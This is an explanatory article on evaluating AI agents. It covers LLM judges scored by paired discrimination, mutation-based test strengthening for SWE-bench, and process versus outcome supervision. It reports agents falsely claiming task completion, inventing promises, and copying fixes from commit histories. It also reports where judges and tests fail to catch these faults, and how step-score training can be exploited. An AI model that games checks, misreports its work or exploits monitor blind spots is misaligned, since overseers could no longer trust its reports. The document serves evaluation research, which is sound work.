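The objection holds for specifications that include steps out of habit. For each required step, a developer can ask what would happen if the agent always skipped or moved it. Skipping the eligibility check would eventually cost money. Reading the policy after looking up the order would make no difference, so the specification should allow either sequence.

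## Comparing each faulty run with its clean original

After setting the equivalent mutants aside, an evaluator can score a model judge by its recall, which is the share of faulty runs that it flags, or one minus the miss rate. A judge that flags every run has a recall of 100%, even though it can't tell a faulty run from a sound one.

Some current models report a mistake in most runs, whether the run failed or succeeded. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked four OpenAI models to find the first mistake in 47 failed runs of a coding agent, and mixed in 10 successful runs without telling the models. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each flagged 46 of the 47 failures but also 8 of the 10 successes, a difference of 18 percentage points. The older o3 flagged fewer of the failures, 34, but only 3 of the successes, a difference of 42 points.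 Ten successes are too few for a precise comparison, and a successful run can contain a real mistake that the agent repaired. However, a human annotator flagged only one of the same ten runs.

Checks written as programs can have the same problem. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task. The programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. Most of the wrong rejections Yin and colleagues analysed came from programs that rejected everything. Their main score is therefore the share of invalid solutions a program rejects minus the share of valid ones it fails to accept, so a program that always returns the same verdict scores zero.

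### Subtracting the flags on clean parents

Paired discrimination applies this subtraction to matched runs. The judge reads each faulty run and its clean parent separately, without knowing that they form a pair. For n pairs,

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n = P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | clean parent)

Here b₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the parent. Pairs in which it flags both runs or neither add nothing to the numerator. A judge that flags every faulty run and no parents scores +1, and one that flags faulty runs and parents equally often scores 0.

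Suppose three judges each read 10 refund runs with the eligibility check deleted, along with the 10 clean parents:

| Judge | Flags both | Only the faulty run | Only the parent | Neither | Recall | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Suspicious | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | +0.3 |
| Cautious | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | +0.6 |

The cautious judge has the lowest recall but best separates the faulty runs from the clean ones. McNemar's exact test checks whether chance could explain such a result. If the fault had no effect on the verdicts, a judge that flagged only one run in a pair would be equally likely to flag either. The suspicious judge's split of 4 to 1 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.375), but the cautious judge's split of 6 to 0 is less likely to (p = 0.031).

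Mohammadi notes that *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) uses the same kind of score for judges that review an agent's action before it takes effect. The score subtracts false rejections of clean cases from correct rejections of the matched faulty cases.

### Five judges on the support desk

Mohammadi measured the paired discrimination of five judges on the test set from the first section, which has 100 clean refund runs and 50 runs for each of six planted faults. The runs cover six situations: a full refund, a refund minus a restocking fee, a closed return window, a non-refundable item, an order that belongs to someone else, and an order the shop has already refunded. In the last four, the agent should pass the case to a person.

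The first judge is a set of eight fixed rules. The second is the reply-only judge, also from the first section, which is Qwen2.5 14B running on a single workstation. The third, the step judge, is the same model, but it reads every thought, tool call and observation, with instructions to check each step against the procedure. The fourth takes a majority vote over three samples from the step judge. The fifth uses the step judge's prompt with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

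| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Reply-only, 14B | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Step judge, 14B | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Vote of three, 14B | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| Step judge, 8B | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The last column covers only the 251 faulty runs whose parents were among the 100 clean runs, so it doesn't equal the difference between the other two. The 8B judge would rank first on recall alone.

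The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be wrong.

Splitting the results by fault shows where the reply-only judge's recall comes from. The first four faults leave the reply unchanged.

| Planted fault | Reply-only: flagged | Reply-only: Δ | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: Δ |
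|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Policy requested for an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Eligibility check skipped | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Unauthorised amount refunded | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped early with a holding message | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise added to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

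The zeros in the first four rows were inevitable because the reply-only judge reads the same text for the faulty run and its parent. The recall figures beside them are surprising, because a developer who saw only those would conclude that the judge catches three-quarters of skipped eligibility checks, when it detects none of them.

The judge's recall depended on where the faults occurred. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 clean runs on orders already refunded, but none of the 50 other clean runs. It flagged these clean runs despite the explanation in its prompt that unseen steps are not evidence of a failure. An agent can skip the check before a refund, or refund the wrong amount, only when a refund is due, so those two faults occurred in situations where the judge often flagged clean runs too.

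The judge's apparent gain falls to zero only when each run with a skipped check is compared with its own clean original. A comparison with all clean runs would leave an apparent gain of 41 points, because the judge flagged 74% of runs with a skipped check and 33% of all clean runs.

Recall also changed when the faults and the judge stayed the same. Two months later, Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. The reply-only judge's recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and its paired discrimination on them stayed at zero.

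### Why splitting faults into silent and loud is not enough

An evaluator might try to fix recall by reporting it separately for silent and loud faults. The reply-only judge flagged 45% of the silent faults and 84% of the loud ones, which suggests that it often misses bad procedure but catches most bad outcomes.

This judge isn't shown the outcome, so it can't detect a wrong refund that the reply doesn't reveal. Of its 105 flags on loud faults, 55 were on runs whose reply was identical to the parent's. After pairing, its score was +0.39 on loud faults, all from runs that stopped early, and +0.05 on silent faults, all from invented promises.

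Only one loud fault and one silent fault changed the reply, so the paired scores can't show that this judge is better at detecting loud faults in general. The difference may only mean that a holding message is easier to spot than a false promise. Mohammadi recommends giving each fault two labels, one for whether it breaks the outcome and one for whether it changes anything the judge reads. The second label has to be set separately for each judge.

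### What the judge reads and what its prompt asks for

The step judge and the reply-only judge differ in what they read and in their instructions. To separate the effects of these differences, Mohammadi wrote down the planned comparisons and then tested every combination of reading material and instructions with the 14B model. This time each of the 300 faulty runs could be compared with its clean original, which required 141 clean runs.

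| What the model read | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

When the reply was unchanged, no instruction made up for the missing steps. The score of −0.01 comes from a single pair in which the software returned different verdicts for identical input. Showing the steps raised the score to +0.69, even though the prompt told the model to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. Telling the model to check each step raised the score to +1.00.

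That last gain came entirely from two faults, invented product codes and repeated lookups. With the steps visible but instructions to judge the reply, the model flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 invented product codes and 6 of 50 repeated lookups. In 25 of the 100 refunds, the customer received the right amount and the reply was accurate, yet the model reported the missing check despite its instructions. A developer who gives an existing reply judge access to the full record should therefore rewrite its prompt too, because the judge may otherwise miss faults that look less serious.

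When the fault did change the reply, seeing the steps made no measurable difference. The gain was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.16.

### The same test on clinical agents

Mohammadi's results come from one simulated desk and two small models, so apart from the zeros on unchanged replies, the figures may not apply to other settings. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same measure on agents that work with simulated electronic health records. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, 137 by real agents and the rest scripted, and made 416 faulty runs from them, each with one planted fault. The faults included looking up the wrong patient, ordering ten times the right dose, and skipping a laboratory check before an order. Six publicly downloadable models judged the runs and were told to examine each step. The table gives their averages.

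| What the judges read | Correct runs flagged | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the tool calls | 39% | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Also the record system's responses | 7% | +0.81 | +0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | +0.81 | +0.59 |

The judges that read only the answer did no better when the fault changed that answer. A wrong laboratory value can look as plausible as the right one, so a judge needs something to compare it with. For misreported clinical values, giving the judge the record system's responses raised the score by 0.64.

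Changing the prompt in Ghafouri's experiment made a difference of at most 0.10, much less than in Mohammadi's. But the two experiments varied different things. Mohammadi's weaker prompt restricted the judge to faults that showed in the reply, whereas under Ghafouri's broadest prompt the judge assessed whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely.

Giving a judge more to read can also make its judgments worse. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered the score on misreported values by 0.18. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a larger drop when models judged single answers instead of agent runs. The judges had to notice when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such answers. When it also received an incomplete register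 that listed the old standard as still in force, it caught 1. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9. Warning the judges that the register was incomplete restored most of the catches for both models but also brought back false alarms.

### Faults the step judges missed

The step judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, even though its prompt included a rule that the reply may assert only what the observations support. In one of these runs, the reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a linked subscription, but there is no such cancellation in the tool results. The judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

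By Mohammadi's keyword count, 39 of the judge's 41 explanations for these misses mention the reply, and 11 mention the invented promise and accept it, so the judge had not simply overlooked the reply. A majority vote over three samples tripled the cost without helping. It missed 42 of the promises, and in 32 of those cases no sample had flagged the run.

These figures come from only four invented sentences, but other studies found similar weaknesses. Misreported values were the hardest fault for Ghafouri's judges, who scored +0.45 even when they could read everything. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had passed a run as safe, and in nine of them the judge had written that the reported value contradicted the record. Judges might catch some of these cases if the prompt listed a false report as a reason to reject the run.

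The weakness also appears with false claims that nobody planted. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge customer-service runs in which the agent had either completed the task or falsely said so. The best combination of model and prompt rated the false claim as more suspicious than a real success no more than 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The judges rated runs as more complete when the closing message used confident phrases such as "successfully", whether or not the agent had completed the task.

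The 8B judge failed in a different way, by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, and it gave only 15 distinct explanations. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was still 0.85 because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. The flags did not help distinguish faulty runs from clean ones, but the judge named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so a developer could use it to help locate a fault that another check had found.

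Mohammadi tried only one 8B model with one prompt, so the result doesn't show that small models can't judge agents. One of Ghafouri's judges, Qwen3 8B, is the same size and scored +0.67.

### What a clean parent does not control for

Two judges with similar paired discrimination (Δ) can suit different jobs. In Ghafouri's study, gpt-oss 120B scored +0.77 and flagged 96% of faulty runs and 14% of correct ones. Gemma 3 27B scored +0.81 and flagged 85% of faulty runs and 3% of correct ones. At these rates, in 10,000 runs of which 500 were faulty, gpt-oss 120B would catch 480 faulty runs and raise 1,330 false alarms, while Gemma 3 27B would catch 425 and raise 285. A hospital with enough staff to review every flag might prefer gpt-oss 120B. Evaluators should therefore report both flag rates alongside Δ.

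Pairing also gives a judge full credit for noticing traces of the edit, because the clean original doesn't contain them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from a benchmark with planted errors. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, because the method for planting the error left later steps without any. Models trained on these runs located at least 99.7% of the errors. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without that training lost at most 9 points, so this problem is greatest for judges trained on planted faults.

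Harmless edits can partly test whether judges are reacting to signs of editing instead of the fault itself. Ghafouri reordered the fields in a tool call or added a trailing zero to a number in 60 correct runs, and the judges' verdicts changed little. This suggests that the judges were not reacting to editing in general, but a particular fault can still leave its own signs that a run was edited.

Shah and colleagues used a stricter control that keeps the suspicious feature but makes it correct. They paired each answer citing a replaced standard with the identical answer to a question about an earlier date, when the standard was still in force. In a pilot, this exposed a model that flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date in the question. On the refund desk, an evaluator could keep the agent's actions the same and change only the return window. A refund 21 days after purchase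 is right under a 30-day policy and wrong under a 14-day one. A judge that flags both runs is reacting to the late return without comparing it with the policy.

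## What stronger tests of the final result can and cannot catch

An outcome check may accept a wrong result because its tests are weak. For example, the two tests for the refund program in the first section passed a version that pays nothing on day 30. Adding a test for day 30 would catch that error. An outcome check may also accept a correct result that the agent reached by a faulty process, such as paying an eligible customer without checking eligibility. No test of the refund itself can reveal the missing eligibility check, because the refund is correct.

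Coding benchmarks show what stronger tests can catch, because evaluators can run a patch (a set of changes to a program) against as many tests as they like. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem from SWE-bench Verified that requires changing the output format of a function called `escape()`. Another function, `urlize()`, uses that output when it processes web addresses. The developers' fix, called the reference patch, updates both functions. A patch by the agent Trae updates only `escape()`, so `urlize()` is still written for the old format, but the patch passes because the tests check only `escape()`.

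### Using wrong patches to find missing tests

Mutation testing can find such gaps without waiting for an agent to fall into them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, applied it to all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 as the language model. Their method has six steps:

1. The model reads the problem, the reference patch and the existing tests, then writes more tests, including some for unusual cases.
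2. It looks for new tests that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general.
3. Software identifies the lines of code that the patch affects, and the model adds tests for any of those lines that no test runs.
4. The model writes up to two mutants of the reference patch, each meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests.
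5. A majority vote of three models discards mutants unrelated to the problem and labels the rest as equivalent to the reference patch or not.
6. If a wrong mutant passes the enlarged test suite, the model writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One problem asks for a file reader that accepts commands and the missing-data marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant that accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No" passed the original tests because they used only those two spellings. Adding a test with "No" catches it.

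Yu and colleagues then ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

Mutation caused only part of this. The tests the model wrote before the line-coverage and mutation stages lowered the agents' scores by 10.3 points on average. Covering the remaining lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding the mutants increased it to 14.6.

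### PROBE's stricter filter

Li and colleagues' method, PROBE, starts by generating mutants of the reference patch. It makes small changes with 32 fixed operators and also asks a language model for ten wrong variants per problem. It then discards variants that appear equivalent to the reference patch and keeps those that pass every original test. At least one variant survived in 385 of the 500 problems (77%). The language model produced survivors in 380 problems, and the fixed operators in only 50.

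PROBE then shows a model each survivor and asks for tests that would expose it. A new test must pass on the reference patch and fail on at least one survivor. It must also pass on rewritten versions of the reference patch that behave identically, for example with different variable names or a different kind of loop. Finally, a model screens out tests that still seem to depend on how the reference patch is implemented. The checks for this dependence removed 23% of the candidate tests, leaving 1,014 tests for 211 problems.

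These tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Seven agents appear in both studies with the same original score:

| Agent | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
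| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| Trae (June 2025 version) | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

SWE-ABS lowers scores by about twice as many points as PROBE. It may catch more wrong patches or reject more correct ones, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. PROBE's suite is probably incomplete too. Li and colleagues compared it with an earlier method, UTBoost, on the same agents' patches. UTBoost rejected 129 patches and PROBE rejected 329, but only 14 patches were rejected by both.

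### Why added tests can reject correct patches

Let C be the set of correct patches and A the set that a test suite accepts. A patch has to pass every test, so adding tests produces a new accepted set A′ that is contained in A. It follows that

wrong patches accepted: A′ ∖ C ⊆ A ∖ C

correct patches rejected: C ∖ A ⊆ C ∖ A′

Adding tests can't let more wrong patches pass, but it also can't make a wrongly rejected correct patch pass. That requires loosening or removing a test, as SWE-ABS does when an equivalent mutant fails.

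That step didn't catch everything. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems by hand and found 53 with new tests tied to the reference patch. One problem concerned pytest, a testing tool that crashed when displaying certain binary data. The reference patch fixed the crash and also happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters. One of the new tests required that limit, so it would have rejected a patch that fixed the crash but displayed more text.

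Yu and colleagues corrected the overly strict tests by hand before counting the 2,184 rejections. If we exclude the 53 problems that had such tests, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches. Those 53 problems are 10.6% of all the problems. Yu and colleagues call this figure a false-negative rate, but it is not the share of correct patches the tests would reject.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one problem, agents had to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a database password to another program. A new test supplied the password as a number instead of text, and 25 patches that had passed the original tests failed it. The reference patch converts numbers to text, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the problem doesn't mention numeric passwords, so whether those patches are wrong depends on whether a developer should have inferred the need to handle them.

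For PROBE, Li and colleagues examined 66 of the rejected patches and found only one ambiguous case. This suggests few false rejections, although they judged the patches themselves. Similarity to the reference patch can't settle such cases, because correct patches can differ from it. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' code, some by changing a different part of the program.

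An evaluator can keep a set of wrong patches and a set of correct alternatives to the reference patch, then run every new version of the test suite on both to measure how often it accepts wrong patches and rejects correct ones. A mutation score covers only the wrong patches, so a suite that rejected everything except the reference patch would score perfectly.

### Where SWE-bench Verified stands now

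OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many tests reject correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that isn't in the problem. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, but the 82 flawed problems are still 16% of the full 500.

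The other reason is that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference patch or details of the problem's text for some tasks. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1. Training data can thus help a model pass even an unfair test. Stronger tests can't remove this advantage, because a correct patch recalled from training will pass any fair test.

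OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. But harder problems don't guarantee better tests. When Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 of its problems, the new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch for 97 of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests checked too little. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026.

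### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the patch

Project maintainers want more from a patch than passing tests. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, without telling them who had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still found that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches.

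Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these failures. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Human contributors can normally revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to, so the result doesn't mean they couldn't produce an acceptable patch.

Newer benchmarks build the maintainer's standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, for which maintainers wrote the criteria for tasks in their own projects. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Ordinary tests check behaviour, fixed rules limit which files and how many lines the patch may change, and a model judges qualities such as readability.

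FrontierCode tries to limit both kinds of error described above. Each task's author writes a deliberately wrong solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes a valid alternative and checks that it isn't rejected. For open-ended tasks, a model adapts the tests to details such as the function names the agent chose. This reduces unfair rejections, but the model could also adjust a test until a faulty patch passes.

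One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the rest straight to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of that text would pass in both cases. But if a developer later redirected the function's output, the warning would be split between two places. The maintainer's criteria therefore require the whole warning to go through the function.

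When Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a larger and stricter version of the benchmark in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%. The score is a weighted total of the criteria met, so it doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's patches.

Reading a patch reveals much more than running a test suite, but it is still an outcome check because the patch doesn't show whether the agent investigated the problem, guessed the fix or copied it.

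### Making process faults visible in the end state

A wider outcome check can catch a process fault if the fault changes some part of the result. An agent that edits one function without looking for the code that depends on it may break that code. A test of the whole sequence can reveal this, as PROBE's test of `escape()` and `urlize()` together did for Trae's patch. Of the 66 rejections that Li and colleagues examined, 27 came from such end-to-end tests, 36 from new inputs, and 3 from tests that changed an object's state before using it.

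The refund desk can use similar checks:

| Process fault | Wider outcome check | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent also changes the customer's address | Compare all records, not just the refund | The forbidden change |
| The agent emails the order details to the wrong person | Include sent messages in the end state | The side effect |
| The agent pays without checking eligibility | Require the refund record to contain a valid approval number issued by the eligibility check | The missing check |
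| The agent assumes a 30-day return window without reading the policy | Run the agent again under a 14-day policy | The habit, but not which earlier runs contained it |
| The agent opens another customer's record and changes nothing | None | Nothing |

The approval number works because the desk changed its software so that a proper check leaves evidence in the final records. FrontierCode similarly runs the tests that agents write on the original, unfixed program, where they must fail. This is likely to catch an agent that adds a meaningless test to satisfy the instructions, because such a test would usually pass on the broken program too.

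Held-out inputs, meaning cases the agent hasn't seen, work differently for code and for refunds. An evaluator can run the same patch on new inputs because a patch is a program, but a refund is a single action, so testing another order means running the agent again. The new run may show that the agent tends to skip the check, but it can't show whether the agent skipped it in an earlier run.

Well-chosen cases help even if the agent makes the mistake only occasionally. Suppose an agent skips the eligibility check in 10% of runs, regardless of the order, and always pays the refund when it skips the check. If 5% of orders are ineligible, only 0.5% of ordinary runs will end in a wrongful refund. The chance of seeing at least one wrongful refund in 50 runs is 22% with ordinary orders (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), compared with 99.5% if all the orders are ineligible (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The 99.5% figure is too high if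 the agent skips the check mainly when an order looks obviously eligible.

Wider checks can also be too strict. A limit on the number of changed files may reject a correct patch that had to change more files. A ban on any change beyond the refund would reject an agent that properly added a note to the customer's account.

Some process faults don't change the final result, so no outcome check can detect them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models tested on SWE-Bench Pro copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. If a copied fix is identical to the reference patch, it passes every test that the reference patch passes. Removing the fix from the history would prevent this kind of copying, but detecting it requires a record of what the agent opened. A check that reads this record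 is a step check, even if an evaluator counts the record as part of the end state.

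## Whether checking the steps does better: evidence from process supervision

A step check covers reasoning that an outcome check doesn't, but it can still miss faults there. Much of the evidence on whether step checks catch these faults comes from research on training models. In outcome supervision, a model learns only from whether its final answer was right, while in process supervision it learns from feedback on each step, usually of a mathematical solution.

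### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two methods on school arithmetic problems. They trained one version of a model on final answers, by sampling many solutions and keeping those that ended in the right number, and another to imitate full solutions written by people. For each version, they measured how often the answer was wrong, and had people read the right-answer solutions and count those with at least one wrong step. They call this second measure trace error, and it is the hidden-fault share of an answer match.

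The model wrote 96 solutions for each problem. The final choice came from either a majority vote or a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
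| Written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar answers but different reasoning. One solution from the model trained on final answers includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the correct answer of 12 face masks. The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

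The reward model trained on outcomes was surprisingly good at judging individual steps. It was trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its predictions for each step matched people's step labels 85% of the time and matched outcome-based labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step can help the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

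*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels, with people marking 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Each reward model picked one solution from many for each problem, and its score was the share of picks with the right answer. The model trained on steps scored 78.2% on the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

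The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions. Step labels still worked best. Labels based only on the final answer worked worst, partly because they mark a solution as good even when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

### What a training result shows about evaluation

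These experiments mostly compare kinds of supervision by the models they produce. Lightman and colleagues' scores don't measure whether a check will flag a faulty run that has the right outcome, which is what an evaluator wants to know. A reward model would get full credit for picking any right-answer solution to a problem, even if all of those solutions contained a wrong step. The labels also provide relatively little evidence about silent faults, because Lightman and colleagues mostly gave the labellers convincing solutions that reached wrong answers and so had to contain a mistake.

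Uesato and colleagues' trace error comes closer, because people read the steps of solutions that reached the right answer. Replacing the majority vote with a reward model cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% for the model trained on written solutions. The reward model must therefore have tended to score solutions with sound steps higher. But it ranked 96 solutions against each other, which is easier than deciding whether a single solution is faulty.

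A check can also be useful for measurement but risky as a training target. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models that score steps learn from imperfect labels, and that a model trained to maximise their scores can exploit their errors without reasoning better. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding good steps in wrong-answer solutions can end up favouring fluent but incorrect reasoning, and keeps the final answer as the main signal to address this. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step feedback can make solutions needlessly long. An evaluator who only measures a finished agent avoids these problems, but they return if the developer keeps adjusting the agent to raise its step score.

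### Why outcome rewards may improve reasoning anyway

Sound reasoning usually leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding right answers may improve the reasoning too. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. In the training method they analyse, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. Each solution scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes solutions scoring above the group's average more likely and those scoring below it less likely.

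Let p be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, α the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the probability of a right answer after incorrect reasoning. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantage over the other solutions is

correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

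Whenever α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive advantage and becomes more common.

In the terms used earlier, β is the answer check's miss rate, P(pass | fault), so α − β is the check's flag rate on faulty solutions minus its flag rate on sound ones. The theorem implies that outcome training improves reasoning only if the outcome check already distinguishes sound from faulty reasoning to some degree.

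For the refund agent, that difference may be small. Suppose 95% of orders are eligible. An agent that always checks eligibility gets every case right (α = 1), and one that pays everybody gets 95% right (β = 0.95), so training only weakly favours checking. If every order in the training data is eligible, training doesn't favour checking at all. If the eligibility tool is down in 10% of runs, so that a careful agent can't pay, α falls to about 0.9, below β, and training favours skipping the check. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

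The assumption is also about faulty solutions on average. A fault that never affects the answer receives the same reward as sound reasoning, so training reinforces it just as much, even if α is far above β overall.

A second theoretical argument concerns the amount of data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, assume that each step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards. A learner that has only the totals can then estimate the value of each step, much as a shopper could work out individual prices from the totals of many different baskets. For runs of H steps and n recorded runs, the error in estimating how well a new agent would do is at most a constant times

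H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here C measures how well the recorded runs cover the steps the new agent would take, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With everything else fixed, doubling the number of steps would require eight times as many runs to keep the same bound. That is fast growth, but much slower than the exponential growth that earlier analyses suggested.

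Jia and colleagues assume that the outcome is the sum of the steps' scores, which limits what their result proves about silent faults. In their model, a bad step always lowers the total unless better steps make up for it. But when the refund agent skips the eligibility check for a customer who is eligible, its outcome score doesn't change, so no number of such scores could reveal the omission.

Experiments from 2026 offer some support to each side. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a small model to imitate arithmetic solutions, with planted errors in none, some or all of them. Accuracy, measured as a right answer within two attempts, was 43.6% after training on correct solutions and 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. They then trained the model with rewards for correct final answers, and accuracy rose to about 60%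 whether or not the earlier solutions had been correct. The results show that outcome rewards can restore accuracy, but not whether the steps became sound.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled about 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model and had a language model judge every step. Half of the solutions with correct answers (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step. Across all 388, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and an outcome reward would have reinforced them. The judge probably missed some errors, since it found no wrong steps in 18 of the 609 solutions with wrong answers.

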